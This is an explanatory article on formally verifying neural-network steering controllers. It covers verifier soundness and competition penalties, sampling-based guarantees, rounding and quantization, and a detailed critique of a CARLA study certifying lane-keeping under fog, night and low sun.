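Whether a verifier succeeds also depends on how the network is written. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs without changing the function it computes. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 of the benchmark's questions. SuperSimple, which does not split, proved only 28 of the 96 properties that hold.

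Elsaleh and colleagues save time when an engineer asks a series of similar questions, for example to find the largest fog range that a network tolerates. In the two-neuron network of the first section, the two ReLUs can never both be positive. Once a verifier has proved this for one range of brightness, it can reuse the result for any narrower range, because the result still holds there. Reusing such facts made their verifier up to 1.9 times as fast, but in the worst case one more undecided ReLU doubles the work and cancels the gain.

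### Guarantees from sampling

Engineers can avoid the exponential growth by accepting a guarantee that holds with high probability. NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, offers such guarantees as an alternative to exact analysis. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's method, conformal inference, which needs only sample runs of the network.

In its simplest form, an engineer draws n inputs at random from the input set, runs the network on each and records the largest steering deviation. Then comes one more random draw. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to have produced the largest deviation, so the chance that the last one exceeds the recorded maximum is at most

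1 / (n + 1).

With 999 draws, this is 1 in 1,000. The calculation does not involve the number of layers or parameters, or the type of neuron. Tumlin and colleagues report using conformal inference on large networks that outline regions in lung X-rays, on which exact verification fails.

With random sampling, the engineer can no longer claim that the steering limit holds for every input. Suppose a network steers dangerously only when the fog strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, lies between 0.4100 and 0.4101. A uniform random draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in that interval, so 999 draws have about a 90% chance of missing it entirely. A sound verifier cannot report that the limit holds across the whole range while that interval exists.

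The probability also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. The strength of real fog is not uniformly distributed. If a car enters fog of the dangerous strength, it may stay there for hundreds of camera frames, and the network could fail on all of them.

Sampling can still give engineers statistical evidence about networks that no exact method can handle, but they should report it as such. The competition does not always distinguish statistical results from proofs. NNV and its successor n2v both include conformal inference, so a "holds" verdict from either may be probabilistic.

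### Wrong answers in 2026

The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Penalised answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Most of these errors do not point to false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples his tool reported, and says he has since fixed it. Users can catch an invalid counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't detect a false proof from the tool's output. The published totals combine both kinds of error.

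The organisers may also miss false proofs. They don't know the right answer to most questions, so they accept an answer of "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore earns full points if no other tool finds one.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, declared all 200 properties proved, often in about a second, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because they removed every image for which an extensive search found a counterexample. On another benchmark, with distorted handwritten digits, ACT correctly refuted one of the eight false properties and received a penalty on each of the other seven. ACT's result on the transformers therefore needs an independent check before anyone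 relies on it.

The SoundnessBench benchmark tests directly for false proofs. Some of its questions contain deliberately planted counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. SuperSimple found none of them, PyRAT found 7, and α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the main track came from this benchmark, as did 8 of NeuralSAT's penalties.

One penalty among more than 3,000 answers is a good record for research software. But it is hard to turn that record into a reliability figure for a safety case, because most questions had no known answer to check the tool against.

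### Answers near the limit

Some disagreements between tools come from rounding. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample even if it violated the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem being solved, since a property can hold as written but fail under slightly looser constraints. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct.

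In 2026, the input of a counterexample had to lie exactly within the declared set. The organisers then ran the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and overruled any answer of "holds" from other tools. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the other tools' answers were not overruled.

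If the steering limit is 1.2 degrees and the reference software computes 1.19995 for a supposed counterexample, the tool that found it earns points, and so does a tool that proved the limit holds. Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, but only when the output is this close to the limit, and the rule never enlarges the input set. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so the rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible but doesn't establish which is right.

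### From the verified network to the vehicle

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the vehicle's network rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format keeps only about seven significant digits. So

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

The result of a floating-point calculation depends on the order of the operations, which can differ between processors and software libraries. A proof over real numbers could therefore show that a neuron always outputs 1 even though the vehicle's computer calculates 0.

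Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and a margin can account for ordinary rounding. If an engineer can show that rounding changes the steering by at most r degrees, proving a limit of 1.2 − r is enough. For a network whose proven maximum is 1.0 degrees, rounding would have to add more than 0.2 degrees to exceed the limit. The problem is more serious for a classifier whose two highest scores are almost equal, because a tiny error can change the label. In both cases, someone has to bound the rounding error for the processor and library used in the vehicle.

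The verifier also rounds numbers in its own calculations. PyRAT's developers, at the French research institute CEA-List, say that it accounts for this rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. They don't claim this for the graphics processors it uses for larger networks.

Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that ONNX, the common exchange format in which verifiers receive networks, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. For convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, the documentation they examined gives one sentence and no mathematical definition. Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently. A working group has begun to define a version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

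Specifications had a similar problem, since each tool's developers interpreted the standard language slightly differently. Version 2.0 of the language, released in 2026, has a formal grammar. It also allows non-linear conditions and properties involving several networks, which addresses part of the CAISAR team's criticism.

Manufacturers may also quantize a network, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster and takes less memory. With eight bits, a weight can take 256 values. If these are evenly spaced over a layer's range of weights, rounding moves a weight by up to about 0.2% of that range. Tumlin and colleagues let every weight in one layer vary by this amount and tried to prove that the network would still classify handwritten digits correctly. For one of the layers, they proved this for 69 of 100 images and the other 31 remained undecided, compared with 13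 proved with an older method.

This is progress, but real quantization rounds every layer, and the method becomes much slower when several wide layers vary. It also does not yet model the integer arithmetic that a quantized network may use while running. A manufacturer that verifies the original network and then quantizes it would have to repeat the proof on the quantized version or bound the difference between the two networks.

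### Checking the verifier

A small mistake in a verifier can produce a false proof. Suppose a programmer leaves out the last "− l" in the first section's upper line for a ReLU, u / (u − l) × (z − l). In the two-neuron example, the line is then z/2 instead of (z + 1)/2, and the upper limit on the steering deviation becomes

(2s − 1)/2 + (1 − 2s)/2 = 0.

The verifier would certify that the steering angle never deviates, even though it deviates by one degree at both ends of the brightness range.

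Tool developers usually rule out such mistakes with proofs on paper. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) automate that step in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*. A developer writes the rule for each operation in a small special-purpose language, and their program ProveSound checks that the resulting bounds always contain the true values for any network. It would reject the faulty line. However, it checks only the rules, not the code that implements them, and Singh and colleagues consider the usual libraries too large and complex for general program verifiers to check. A developer can therefore still make a mistake when coding a correct rule into the tool.

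As a simpler safeguard, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each neuron's value lies within the range it has computed. At s = 1 the first neuron outputs 1, while the faulty line allows at most 0.5, so this check would find the mistake. But it can only find errors that the samples reveal, and ACT still received ten penalties.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, of Stony Brook University, built vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track and received no penalties. Its success suggests that building a competitive verifier now takes much less effort, which would help companies that need one for their own networks. But, as with most hand-written verifiers, the evidence that its code is correct comes mostly from its answers to a finite list of questions, which is the kind of evidence a verifier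 is meant to replace with proof.

A verifier could avoid the problem by producing a proof that a separate program can check. The table of splits in the first section is a small example. A checker needs only to confirm that the three successful parts cover the whole brightness range and recompute the bound for each. It can ignore how the verifier chose the cuts, so it can be much shorter and easier to inspect than the verifier. However, the proof may be very long, since a difficult question can require millions of splits. It also does not account for rounding in the vehicle unless the checker models the vehicle's arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs for every "holds" verdict as a longer-term goal, so in 2026 tools could still win points for proofs that nobody had checked.

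## A worked case: how far fog, night and low sun can move the steering

Ghalan and colleagues, of Western Michigan University, compared a verifier's verdicts on steering with what a simulated car did on the road. They took pairs of pictures from the same spot, one clear and one foggy, and calculated how far any blend of the two could move the steering. They did the same for night and low sun. To reach a verdict, they had to convert lane width into a limit on the steering and combine the bounds from many pictures along the road into one number.

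### The car, the roads and the networks

The car is a Tesla Model 3 in the CARLA simulator, with one forward-facing colour camera. The network controls only the steering, which it updates five times a second. A conventional controller holds the speed at 8.9408 m/s (20 mph), so the car travels about 1.8 metres between steering commands.

One route is a highway in Town04, which CARLA describes as a small mountain town with a figure-of-eight highway. The car drives this route in both directions. The other route is a 1.42-mile (2.3 km) loop around CARLA's Town06, a low-density town with large roads of four to six lanes. Ghalan and colleagues call this loop an urban arterial. They exclude its two intersections from every measurement because a conventional controller steers the car through them.

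The networks had to be small because bound propagation takes more computation as networks grow, but small networks are hard to train to drive well. Ghalan and colleagues therefore first trained a larger "teacher" network for each road to copy an expert controller, which steers towards a point a short distance ahead on a known path. The teacher then drove the route itself. Whenever it left its lane, the expert supplied the correct steering for that position, and the researchers added this to the training data. They retrained the teacher and repeated the process until it stayed in its lane. Smaller "student" networks then learned to imitate the teacher and went through the same rounds of driving and correction.

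Only the students went to the verifier. Each road has two:

| Road | Student | Training conditions | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear-trained | clear | 5,152 |
| Highway | mixed-trained | clear, fog, night, low sun | 15,456 |
| Arterial | clear-trained | clear | 50,944 |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | clear, fog, night, low sun | 101,888 |

The arterial students are larger because they needed a larger image to stay in the lane. The largest has almost as many ReLUs as a teacher, which has about 107,000, but in five layers instead of nine. Fewer layers make verification easier. For the same number of neurons, a deeper network had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide, presumably because each layer loosens the ranges it receives from the previous layer.

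### One number for the strength of the fog

At each chosen camera position, or pose, the simulator draws the scene twice, once in clear conditions and once with the disturbance. The input set is every blend of the two pictures:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_cond − x_clear), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

At s = 0 this is the clear picture, and at s = 1 it is the picture with the disturbance at full strength. If fog raises the brightness of a patch of road from 0.5 to 0.7, the patch has brightness 0.582 at s = 0.41. The highway networks take pictures of 84 by 28 colour pixels, or 7,056 numbers, but all of these numbers change linearly with s, so s is the verifier's only unknown.

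The networks receive a cropped and shrunken version of the camera picture. Both operations are linear, so blending two pictures before or after cropping and shrinking gives the same result.

The disturbances are fog, night and low sun. Low sun is the strongest on the arterial, because the surrounding terrain shades the whole road and there is no artificial light. At night the simulator switches on the car's headlights, which brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker.

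Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. In its usual form, a pixel that shows an object d metres away has brightness

J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and β is its density. The formula is appealing because β is a physical quantity. It also reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in brightness over the road part of the picture (R² = 0.848). But the network reacted far more strongly to the calculated fog than to the simulator's fog, so the formula was abandoned. Formulas for night failed in the same way. An engineer who checks a disturbance model against photographs should therefore also compare the network's output on both, because images with closely matching pixels can still produce different steering.

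Real photographs were another option. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, published 4,006 driving pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, each paired with a clear daytime picture of the same scene. They drove each Swiss route twice and matched the pictures by GPS, so the viewpoints match only approximately. They also mounted the camera in front of the windscreen for the clear and night-time drives but behind it for fog, rain and snow. The pairs are good enough for training and testing networks that label each pixel with the type of object it shows, which is their purpose, but not for blending one photograph into the other. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used in an earlier example, half a metre of sideways displacement moves an object 10 metres away by 50 pixels, so an equal blend of the two photographs would show every lane marking twice, each copy at half strength.

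Rain was impossible for the reason already given: two fixed pictures cannot represent something that CARLA draws partly at random.

### From the width of a lane to a limit on the steering

The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car, including its mirrors, is 2.164 metres wide. A centred car therefore has

(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres

to spare on each side. Cross-track error (CTE) is the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane, so 0.668 metres is the CTE budget.

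To turn this distance into a steering angle, Ghalan and colleagues use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel that roll without slipping. Let v be the speed and L the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. With the front wheel at a small angle δ, in radians, the car turns at a rate of

v × δ / L radians per second.

Suppose the steering is wrong by a constant amount Δδ. After t seconds the car points in the wrong direction by v × Δδ × t / L. Its sideways speed is v times that angle, or v² × Δδ × t / L, which starts at zero and grows steadily. Over T seconds the sideways drift adds up to

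y = v² × T² × Δδ / (2L).

Setting y equal to the budget and solving for Δδ gives the largest steering error the car can absorb. The network expresses steering as a fraction of the maximum angle, δmax = 70 degrees, so one more division gives the tolerance:

δtol = 2 × L × CTE / (v² × T² × δmax).

With L = 3.005 metres, CTE = 0.668 metres, v = 8.9408 m/s, T = 1.85 seconds and δmax = 1.2217 radians (70 degrees),

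δtol = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (79.94 × 3.4225 × 1.2217) = 0.0120.

This is 0.0120 times 70 degrees, or about 0.84 degrees. If a car's steering is off by that much for 1.85 seconds, the car travels 16.5 metres, drifts 0.668 metres sideways, and ends up pointing 4.6 degrees away from the lane's direction.

An engineer can look up or measure everything in this formula except T, the time a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T on the highway, from the steering bias at which the car began to leave the lane on some laps. They got 1.85 seconds and used the same value on the arterial without refitting it.

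The tolerance depends on the square of T. With T = 1.5 seconds, roughly the time a human driver needs to react to a surprise, it would be 1.28 degrees instead of 0.84. According to the study, every highway verdict stays the same over a range of T that includes 1.5 seconds. The longest T in that range is 1.7 times the shortest, so the tolerance changes by a factor of about 2.9 across it.

In the formula, the tolerance also falls with the square of the speed. At 60 mph, three times the speed in the study, it would be a ninth as large if everything else stayed the same, which is 0.0013, or about 0.09 degrees.

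### Sixteen bounds at each pose

For each pose p, the verifier has to bound

Δp(s) = δp(s) − δp(0),

the difference between the steering on the blended picture and the steering of the same network on the clear one. Like local robustness, this compares the network only with itself, so Ghalan and colleagues rely on the drives in clear conditions to check that it steers well to begin with.

They computed the bounds with the basic form of CROWN, the straight-line method of Zhang and colleagues. A single bound over the whole range from s = 0 to s = 1 would be loose, so they split the range into 16 equal parts, bounded each separately, and kept the most extreme values.

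A single neuron shows how much splitting the range of s helps. If the neuron's input rises steadily from −1 to 2 as s goes from 0 to 1, CROWN's upper line for the ReLU runs from (−1, 0) to (2, 2). At an input of zero, the line is at 0.67, although the ReLU outputs 0. If the range is split into 16 equal parts, the input changes sign in only one of them, where it runs from −0.0625 to 0.125 and the upper line is at most about 0.04 above the ReLU. In the other 15 parts, the ReLU is a straight line, so the bound is exact.

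Every neuron in the first layer behaves like this one, because each pixel changes linearly with s. In deeper layers the inputs no longer change linearly, but they nearly do over a sixteenth of the range. When the range was split into four parts instead of 16, the bound in one test case was 1.07 times the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues also tried the refined version of CROWN that tunes the slopes of its lines, but it ran far longer and tightened the bounds very little.

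### The average over the lap

The tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but a network's steering can be wrong for a single picture without moving the car much. Ghalan and colleagues first tested the worst single picture on the route. This test rejected networks that drove cleanly, and it ranked two test cases in the wrong order, so changing the threshold could not have fixed it.

They replaced it with the average over the lap. The verifier looks at one pose for every eighth steering command, or about every 14 metres, which gives P = 133 poses on the arterial. The average deviation is

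(Δ1(s1) + Δ2(s2) + … + ΔP(sP)) / P,

and a test case counts as certified if this average stays between −0.0120 and 0.0120 for every possible choice of the strengths s1 to sP. A brief jerk to the left followed by one to the right cancels out in the average, much as it does in the path of the car. An error that keeps its direction does not cancel.

Each pose has its own strength in this rule, so the fog may be thick at one pose and absent 14 metres later. CARLA applies fog evenly along the whole road, so the rule covers far more combinations of strengths than a drive in the simulator can produce. Trying every combination of ten strengths across 133 poses would take 10^133 drives.

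The verifier does not have to check these combinations, because each term of the sum depends only on its own strength. The sum is therefore largest when every term is largest, and the verifier can treat the poses one at a time. For the arterial, this means solving 133 × 16 = 2,128 small problems. The table shows the last step for an invented road with three poses, with deviations given as multiples of the tolerance.

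| Pose | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −1.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | −0.57 | 0.90 |

Both averages lie between −1 and 1, so this road would count as certified, even though the deviation at poses 1 and 2 could exceed the tolerance.

### The sixteen test cases

A test case is one network on one road in one condition. There are 16 cases, covering two networks on each of two roads in four conditions, including clear weather. In each case, the car drove three laps and failed if it left its lane at any point. Before any verification, Ghalan and colleagues required the mixed-trained networks to stay in the lane in all four conditions, and the clear-trained networks to do so only in clear weather.

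The table gives the largest distance from the centre of the lane in metres, against a budget of 0.67.

| Road | Network | Condition | Drive | Largest CTE (m) | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear-trained | clear | passed | 0.28 | certified (vacuous) |
| Highway | clear-trained | fog | passed | 0.40 | certified |
| Highway | clear-trained | night | failed | left lane | not certified |
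| Highway | clear-trained | low sun | failed | left lane | not certified |
| Highway | mixed-trained | clear | passed | 0.12 | certified (vacuous) |
| Highway | mixed-trained | fog | passed | 0.11 | certified |
| Highway | mixed-trained | night | passed | 0.26 | certified |
| Highway | mixed-trained | low sun | passed | 0.16 | certified |
| Arterial | clear-trained | clear | passed | 0.42 | certified (vacuous) |
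| Arterial | clear-trained | fog | failed | left lane | not certified |
| Arterial | clear-trained | night | failed | left lane | not certified |
| Arterial | clear-trained | low sun | failed | left lane | not certified |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | clear | passed | 0.40 | certified (vacuous) |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | fog | passed | 0.59 | not certified |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | night | passed | 0.30 | not certified |
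| Arterial | mixed-trained | low sun | passed | 0.67 | certified |

Any network would pass the four clear cases, because in each one the clear picture is compared with itself and the deviation is zero.

In 10 of the other 12 cases, the verdict matched the outcome of the drive. The car stayed in its lane in all five cases that the verifier certified, although it used up the whole budget under low sun on the arterial. The verifier rejected the remaining seven, and the car left its lane in five of them.

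On the highway, all six informative verdicts match the driving results. The most interesting is for the network trained only in clear conditions and tested in fog. The verifier certified it from pairs of still pictures, and the car then drove the foggy laps without leaving its lane.

In some refused cases, the bound was far above the tolerance. On the highway, it reached 4 times the tolerance. For the clear-trained network at night on the arterial, it reached 13 times, equivalent to a steady steering error of about 11 degrees.

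### Worse at partial strength

An engineer who has rejected a test case wants to know which strength of the disturbance causes the problem. Ghalan and colleagues therefore looked for the single strength that produces the largest average deviation when applied along the whole road.

On the highway this was always s = 1, meaning that fog, darkness and low sun were never worse at partial strength than at full strength.

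In four of the six cases on the arterial, the deviation was largest at a strength well below 1. In fog, the clear-trained network's average deviation was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.01 times, just over the limit, at s = 0.41. The difference was much larger under low sun, where the average deviation was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength (about 0.3 degrees) and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 (about 1.6 degrees).

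It may seem odd that less of a disturbance can do more harm, but two ReLUs are enough to produce the effect. Take

y = ReLU(2s) − ReLU(4s − 2).

The first term moves the steering in one direction as soon as s rises above 0. The second term starts at s = 0.5 and grows twice as fast in the opposite direction. The deviation is therefore 0 in clear air (s = 0), climbs to 1 at s = 0.5, and returns to 0 in full fog (s = 1), so someone who tested the network only in those two conditions would measure no deviation.

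From these two cases, Ghalan and colleagues conclude that bounds must also cover conditions that a test campaign doesn't capture. Checking only the rendered conditions would have put both cases within the limit, yet in both the car left its lane on every lap. They attribute these failures to the larger deviations at partial strength, and write that the failure "was between the test cases the whole time". But the laps were at full strength, and nobody has yet driven the car at s = 0.41 or s = 0.60. The researchers call their evidence for failures between test cases preliminary and propose such drives as the next step.

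### The two cars that passed without a certificate

The mixed-trained network drove safely on the arterial road in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it for either condition. When a sound verifier fails to certify a network that drives well, people usually suspect a loose bound, but the researchers could rule that out here.

In these two cases, no single strength applied along the whole road pushes the average deviation past the tolerance, which is consistent with the clean drives. But the specification also covers strengths that vary from pose to pose. An engineer can choose the strength at each pose that pushes the steering furthest in one direction, so that deviations don't cancel in the average. Ghalan and colleagues found such strengths for both cases. The average deviation, computed from the network's actual outputs, was 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times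 the tolerance in the opposite direction at night. These are counterexamples to the specification, so no sound verifier could have certified either case, however tight its bounds.

They conclude that the drive and the bound test different things. A lap applies one strength to the whole road, while the bound covers every way the strength could vary along it. That set is much larger, and CARLA's weather settings cannot reproduce it.

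On the highway under low sun, the car left its lane with the clear-trained network, which the verifier did not certify. The search over single strengths did not settle why certification failed. A similar assignment, in which the strength varied along the road, exceeded the limit and explains the failure.

### Why the arterial was harder

There was agreement in all six cases on the highway and in four of six on the arterial. The arterial networks generally strayed further from the centre of the lane. Ghalan and colleagues tested several explanations.

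The larger size of the arterial networks does not seem to explain the wide bounds for fog, because those bounds got wider when the networks were made smaller. The larger input image was not the cause either, since fog remained far outside the tolerance when the arterial was captured at the highway's resolution.

They also checked whether they had trained an unlucky network. Following a plan fixed in advance, they created 16 more mixed-trained networks, in two widths with eight random starting points each. These drove 83 laps under a stricter test than the one used for the table. None passed, and every network that reached the fog laps failed there. Even the arterial teacher used 70 to 77% of the lane budget in fog.

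That leaves the road. The arterial is straight for 74 to 79% of its length, against 51 to 56% for the highway, but its tightest bends are sharper, with radii of 22 to 27 metres against 45 to 63 metres. In the bicycle model, a bend with a 22-metre radius needs a steering angle of about 7.8 degrees, and one with a 45-metre radius needs 3.8. The tolerance is 0.84 degrees on both roads, so a network has to steer to within about 11% of the correct angle in the tighter bend and 22% in the other, if an error there lasts long enough to matter.

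Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the two roads are separate operational design domains, and that a result from one does not carry over to the other without new work.

### Computing time and access

Each test case took the verifier a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving it in the simulator. The researchers argue that verification yields far more evidence for the same computing time, because the bound covers every strength of fog while a simulated drive covers only one.

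Computing the bound takes a few minutes, but first someone has to train a network small enough to verify, and the simulator has to draw a matching pair of pictures at every pose. Training took several attempts. A student matched its teacher 2.7 times more closely when the researchers kept refining the teacher after it already drove within the budget, and the mixed-trained students had to start each round from the previous round's weights instead of from scratch.

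An outside assessor could do the same calculation if the manufacturer handed over the network's weights. Ghalan and colleagues have released their code, trained networks and captured pictures, so anyone can recompute the 16 verdicts.

They consider their method viable for "a narrow aspect" of verifying automated driving, and suggest that manufacturers could include it in their usual checks. They want to extend the input set to rain, snow, glare, dust and combinations of these. Combinations would add more unknowns. Cutting two strengths into 16 parts each gives 256 combinations per pose, and cutting three gives 4,096, so subdivision, which took little computation for a single strength, would soon take a lot.

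## What a steering bound proves about driving, and what it does not

When Ghalan and colleagues certify a network for fog, they prove that, whatever the fog strength at each pose, its average shift in steering from the clear pictures is at most 0.0120 of the maximum angle (0.84 degrees) in either direction. The proof covers only the network's trained weights, the recorded poses and the blended pictures, so a change to any of these means computing the bound again.

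The steering bound does not describe how the car moves, so concluding that the car keeps its lane in fog takes several more steps. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system. Ghalan and colleagues make that connection with a bicycle model, a lap average and one fitted constant, and they publish enough detail for others to test it.

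### A lap average can hide a bad bend

The tolerance of 0.0120 is the steering error a car can withstand for 1.85 seconds, but the certificate compares it with an average over the whole lap. On the arterial, that average covers 133 poses over about three and a half minutes of driving.

Suppose fog shifts the steering by 0.1 (7 degrees) at two neighbouring poses and by nothing anywhere else. The average is 0.2/133 = 0.0015, an eighth of the tolerance, so the network passes easily. But the formula that produced the tolerance also gives the sideways drift from a shift of 0.1 held for 1.85 seconds:

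(0.1 / 0.0120) × 0.668 = 5.6 metres.

The lane is 3.5 metres wide. In principle, the certificate would allow even a 56-degree shift at both poses, because 2 × 0.8/133 is only 0.0120.

The rule does have the safeguard of limiting leftward and rightward shifts separately. Shifts in opposite directions on different bends can cancel in the average when every pose has the same fog strength, but the certificate covers every combination of strengths. One combination has zero fog at all the poses where the shift is to the right, so the leftward shifts have to pass on their own. The largest leftward shifts at each pose can therefore add up to at most 133 × 0.0120, or about 1.6. This means at most 13 of the 133 poses can have a leftward shift above ten times the tolerance, and the same limit applies to rightward shifts. Even one shift that large on a bend could put the car out of its lane.

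The verifier also skips seven of every eight steering commands. A shift of 0.1 that lasts 1.4 seconds could fall entirely between two poses and would move the car 3.2 metres.

A sliding average over 1.85 seconds, or about nine steering commands, would fit the derivation much better. It would need a pose at every command, so about 1,064 poses instead of 133 and eight times the computation, which is still small. Ghalan and colleagues describe only the two extremes, the single worst picture and the whole lap. A sliding average might reject some networks that drive cleanly, as the worst-picture rule did, but it would test the kind of error for which they derived the tolerance.

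The lap average is also a poor guide to how close the car comes to the line. On the arterial, the car driven by the mixed-trained network strayed at most 0.30 metres from the lane centre at night and 0.67 metres under low sun, yet the verifier rejected the night case and certified the low-sun case. One reason for abandoning the worst-picture rule was that it ranked two test cases in the wrong order. Judged by distance from the lane centre, the lap average also ranks these two cases in the wrong order.

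### Two failures that the average does not explain

On the arterial, the clear-trained network's average shift was 0.69 times the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 times under full-strength low sun, yet the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues point to the larger shifts at intermediate strengths, such as s = 0.41 in fog.

Those shifts cannot be the direct cause, because the car drove in both conditions only at full strength. The verifier correctly rejected both cases, since the specification is false for them, but the shifts that make it false did not occur during the drive. At full strength, the tolerance rule would have predicted two clean laps, but neither lap was clean.

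At least three other explanations are possible. The shift may be concentrated on a few bends, as in the example above. Or the car may have had less room than the tolerance assumes. In clear weather this network already strayed up to 0.42 metres from the centre, which leaves only 0.25 metres of the assumed 0.668. If the extra drift comes at the same place and on the same side, the usable tolerance falls to 0.37 of its stated value. The fog shift is well above this reduced tolerance, and the low-sun shift is almost exactly equal to it.

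The third explanation is feedback, which I suspect matters most in general. On a straight road, a lane-following network behaves roughly like

steering = b − k × y,

where y is the car's distance from the lane centre, k is how strongly the network corrects for it, and b is a constant bias. (There is also a correction for heading, which vanishes once the car runs parallel to the lane.) The car settles where the steering is zero, at y = b/k.

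The measured fog shift is 0.58 degrees, or 0.69 times the tolerance. If the network corrects by 2 degrees per metre, the car settles 0.29 metres off centre. If fog makes the lane markings harder to see and the correction drops to 0.8 degrees per metre, the same shift would leave the car 0.73 metres off centre, which is outside the lane. The certificate limits the change in steering at the recorded poses, so it can limit the bias b, but it covers no images from either side of those poses, which would reveal a change in the correction rate k. A network certified to have zero shift could therefore still be unable to return to the centre in fog.

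This seems especially plausible for the clear-trained networks. Their training included recovering from mistakes, but only in clear weather.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. The simulator could draw the scene both clear and foggy at every step of a drive, and the network could steer on the blend at s = 0.41, which would test the intermediate-strength claim directly. Engineers could also plot the shift at each pose near the spot where the car left its lane. A large shift there would suggest a local failure, while a small one would suggest feedback.

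### How much the agreement with the drives is worth

Ghalan and colleagues fitted T, how long a steering error persists, to the highway laps, so it is not very surprising that the resulting threshold separates good highway laps from bad ones. They also chose the lap average during the highway study.

T is hard to interpret as a physical reaction time. In the formula, the car reaches the lane line after 1.85 seconds and is still moving outwards at 0.72 metres per second. Even if the steering error vanished at that moment, the car would cross the line before it could turn back. T therefore has to account for everything the formula leaves out, including how the network corrects itself.

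The highway agreement is still some evidence. All the verdicts stay the same when T varies by a factor of 1.7, so the threshold did not need precise tuning. But any score that ranks the two failing cases above the four passing ones will agree perfectly for some threshold, and a score unrelated to driving would produce that ranking by chance one time in 15.

The arterial is a better test because T was already fixed, and there the verifier's results matched the drive in four of the six informative cases. A much simpler rule, which predicts that a network will keep its lane in a condition only if its training included that condition, is right in all six arterial cases. Overall, the rule is right in 11 of the 12 cases and the verifier in 10.

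That comparison is a little unfair to the verifier, because the mixed-trained networks had to drive cleanly in all four conditions to be included in the study, so their six passes were guaranteed. In the six clear-trained cases, where either outcome was possible, the verifier was right every time and the simple rule missed one, the highway in fog. So the evidence that the bound predicts driving better than the simple rule is a single test case, on the road where the threshold was fitted.

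### What proof adds to dense sampling

A search can treat the 133 poses on the arterial one at a time, as the verifier does, so it doesn't need to sample the 10^133 combinations of fog strengths that Ghalan and colleagues call "impossible to sample". Trying 1,001 strengths at every pose takes 133,133 runs of a small network, which a graphics processor should finish quickly.

The fair comparison for the proof is therefore this search, and the search is already very informative. Suppose it finds an average of half the tolerance. To break the limit, the peaks it missed would have to add another 0.0060 on average. The samples are 0.001 apart, so no peak is more than 0.0005 from a sample, and the steering would have to change at a rate of at least

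0.0060 / 0.0005 = 12 per unit of fog strength,

or 840 degrees per unit, at a typical pose. A network could do this, but it would be strange.

A proof rules it out without anyone having to judge what is strange, and that is worth having in a safety case if the proof takes only a few minutes. The advantage over sampling grows with the number of unknowns. With separate parameters for fog, darkness and glare, sampling at the same density needs a billion runs per pose. Dividing each parameter's range into 16 parts gives 4,096 pieces to bound, though the bounds may need finer divisions. When a property is false, however, an engineer needs only a search, as the counterexamples for the arterial showed.

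The figure of 10^133 would be correct for actual drives. If fog at the first pose makes the car steer left, the image at the second pose changes, so the poses can't be treated separately and every combination is a different drive. The bound does not cover these drives because it is calculated with the car on the recorded poses, whatever the network does.

### What the specification leaves out

The certificate compares a network only with itself, so a network that always steered straight ahead would have a shift of zero in every condition and would be certified for all of them. The clear-weather drives would reveal this fault at the first bend, but they are tests and cover only the situations driven.

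The blends are a weaker substitute for fog than their end points are. At s = 1 the picture is the simulator's own fog. At s = 0.41 it is 59% clear picture and 41% foggy picture, and by the standard fog formula no uniform fog looks like that. Suppose that full fog leaves 74% of an object's contrast at 10 metres and 5% at 100 metres:

| Picture | Contrast left at 10 m | Contrast left at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
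| Full fog | 74% | 5% |
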